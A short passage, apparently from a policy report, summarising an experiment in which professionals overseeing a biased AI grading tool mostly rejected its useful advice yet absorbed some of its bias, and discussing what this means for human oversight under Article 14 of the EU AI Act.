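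Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that they tended to reject an algorithm's advice. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. They ignored much of the AI's useful advice but still adopted some of its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

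The experiment may underestimate how often real overseers would correct bias, because the professionals' pay depended on the applicants' performance and not on fairness, so they had no particular reason to correct it. But many employees are in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The experiment had already given them much of what Article 14 requires, including a warning about the AI's bias, an explanation of each grade and complete freedom to ignore the grades.
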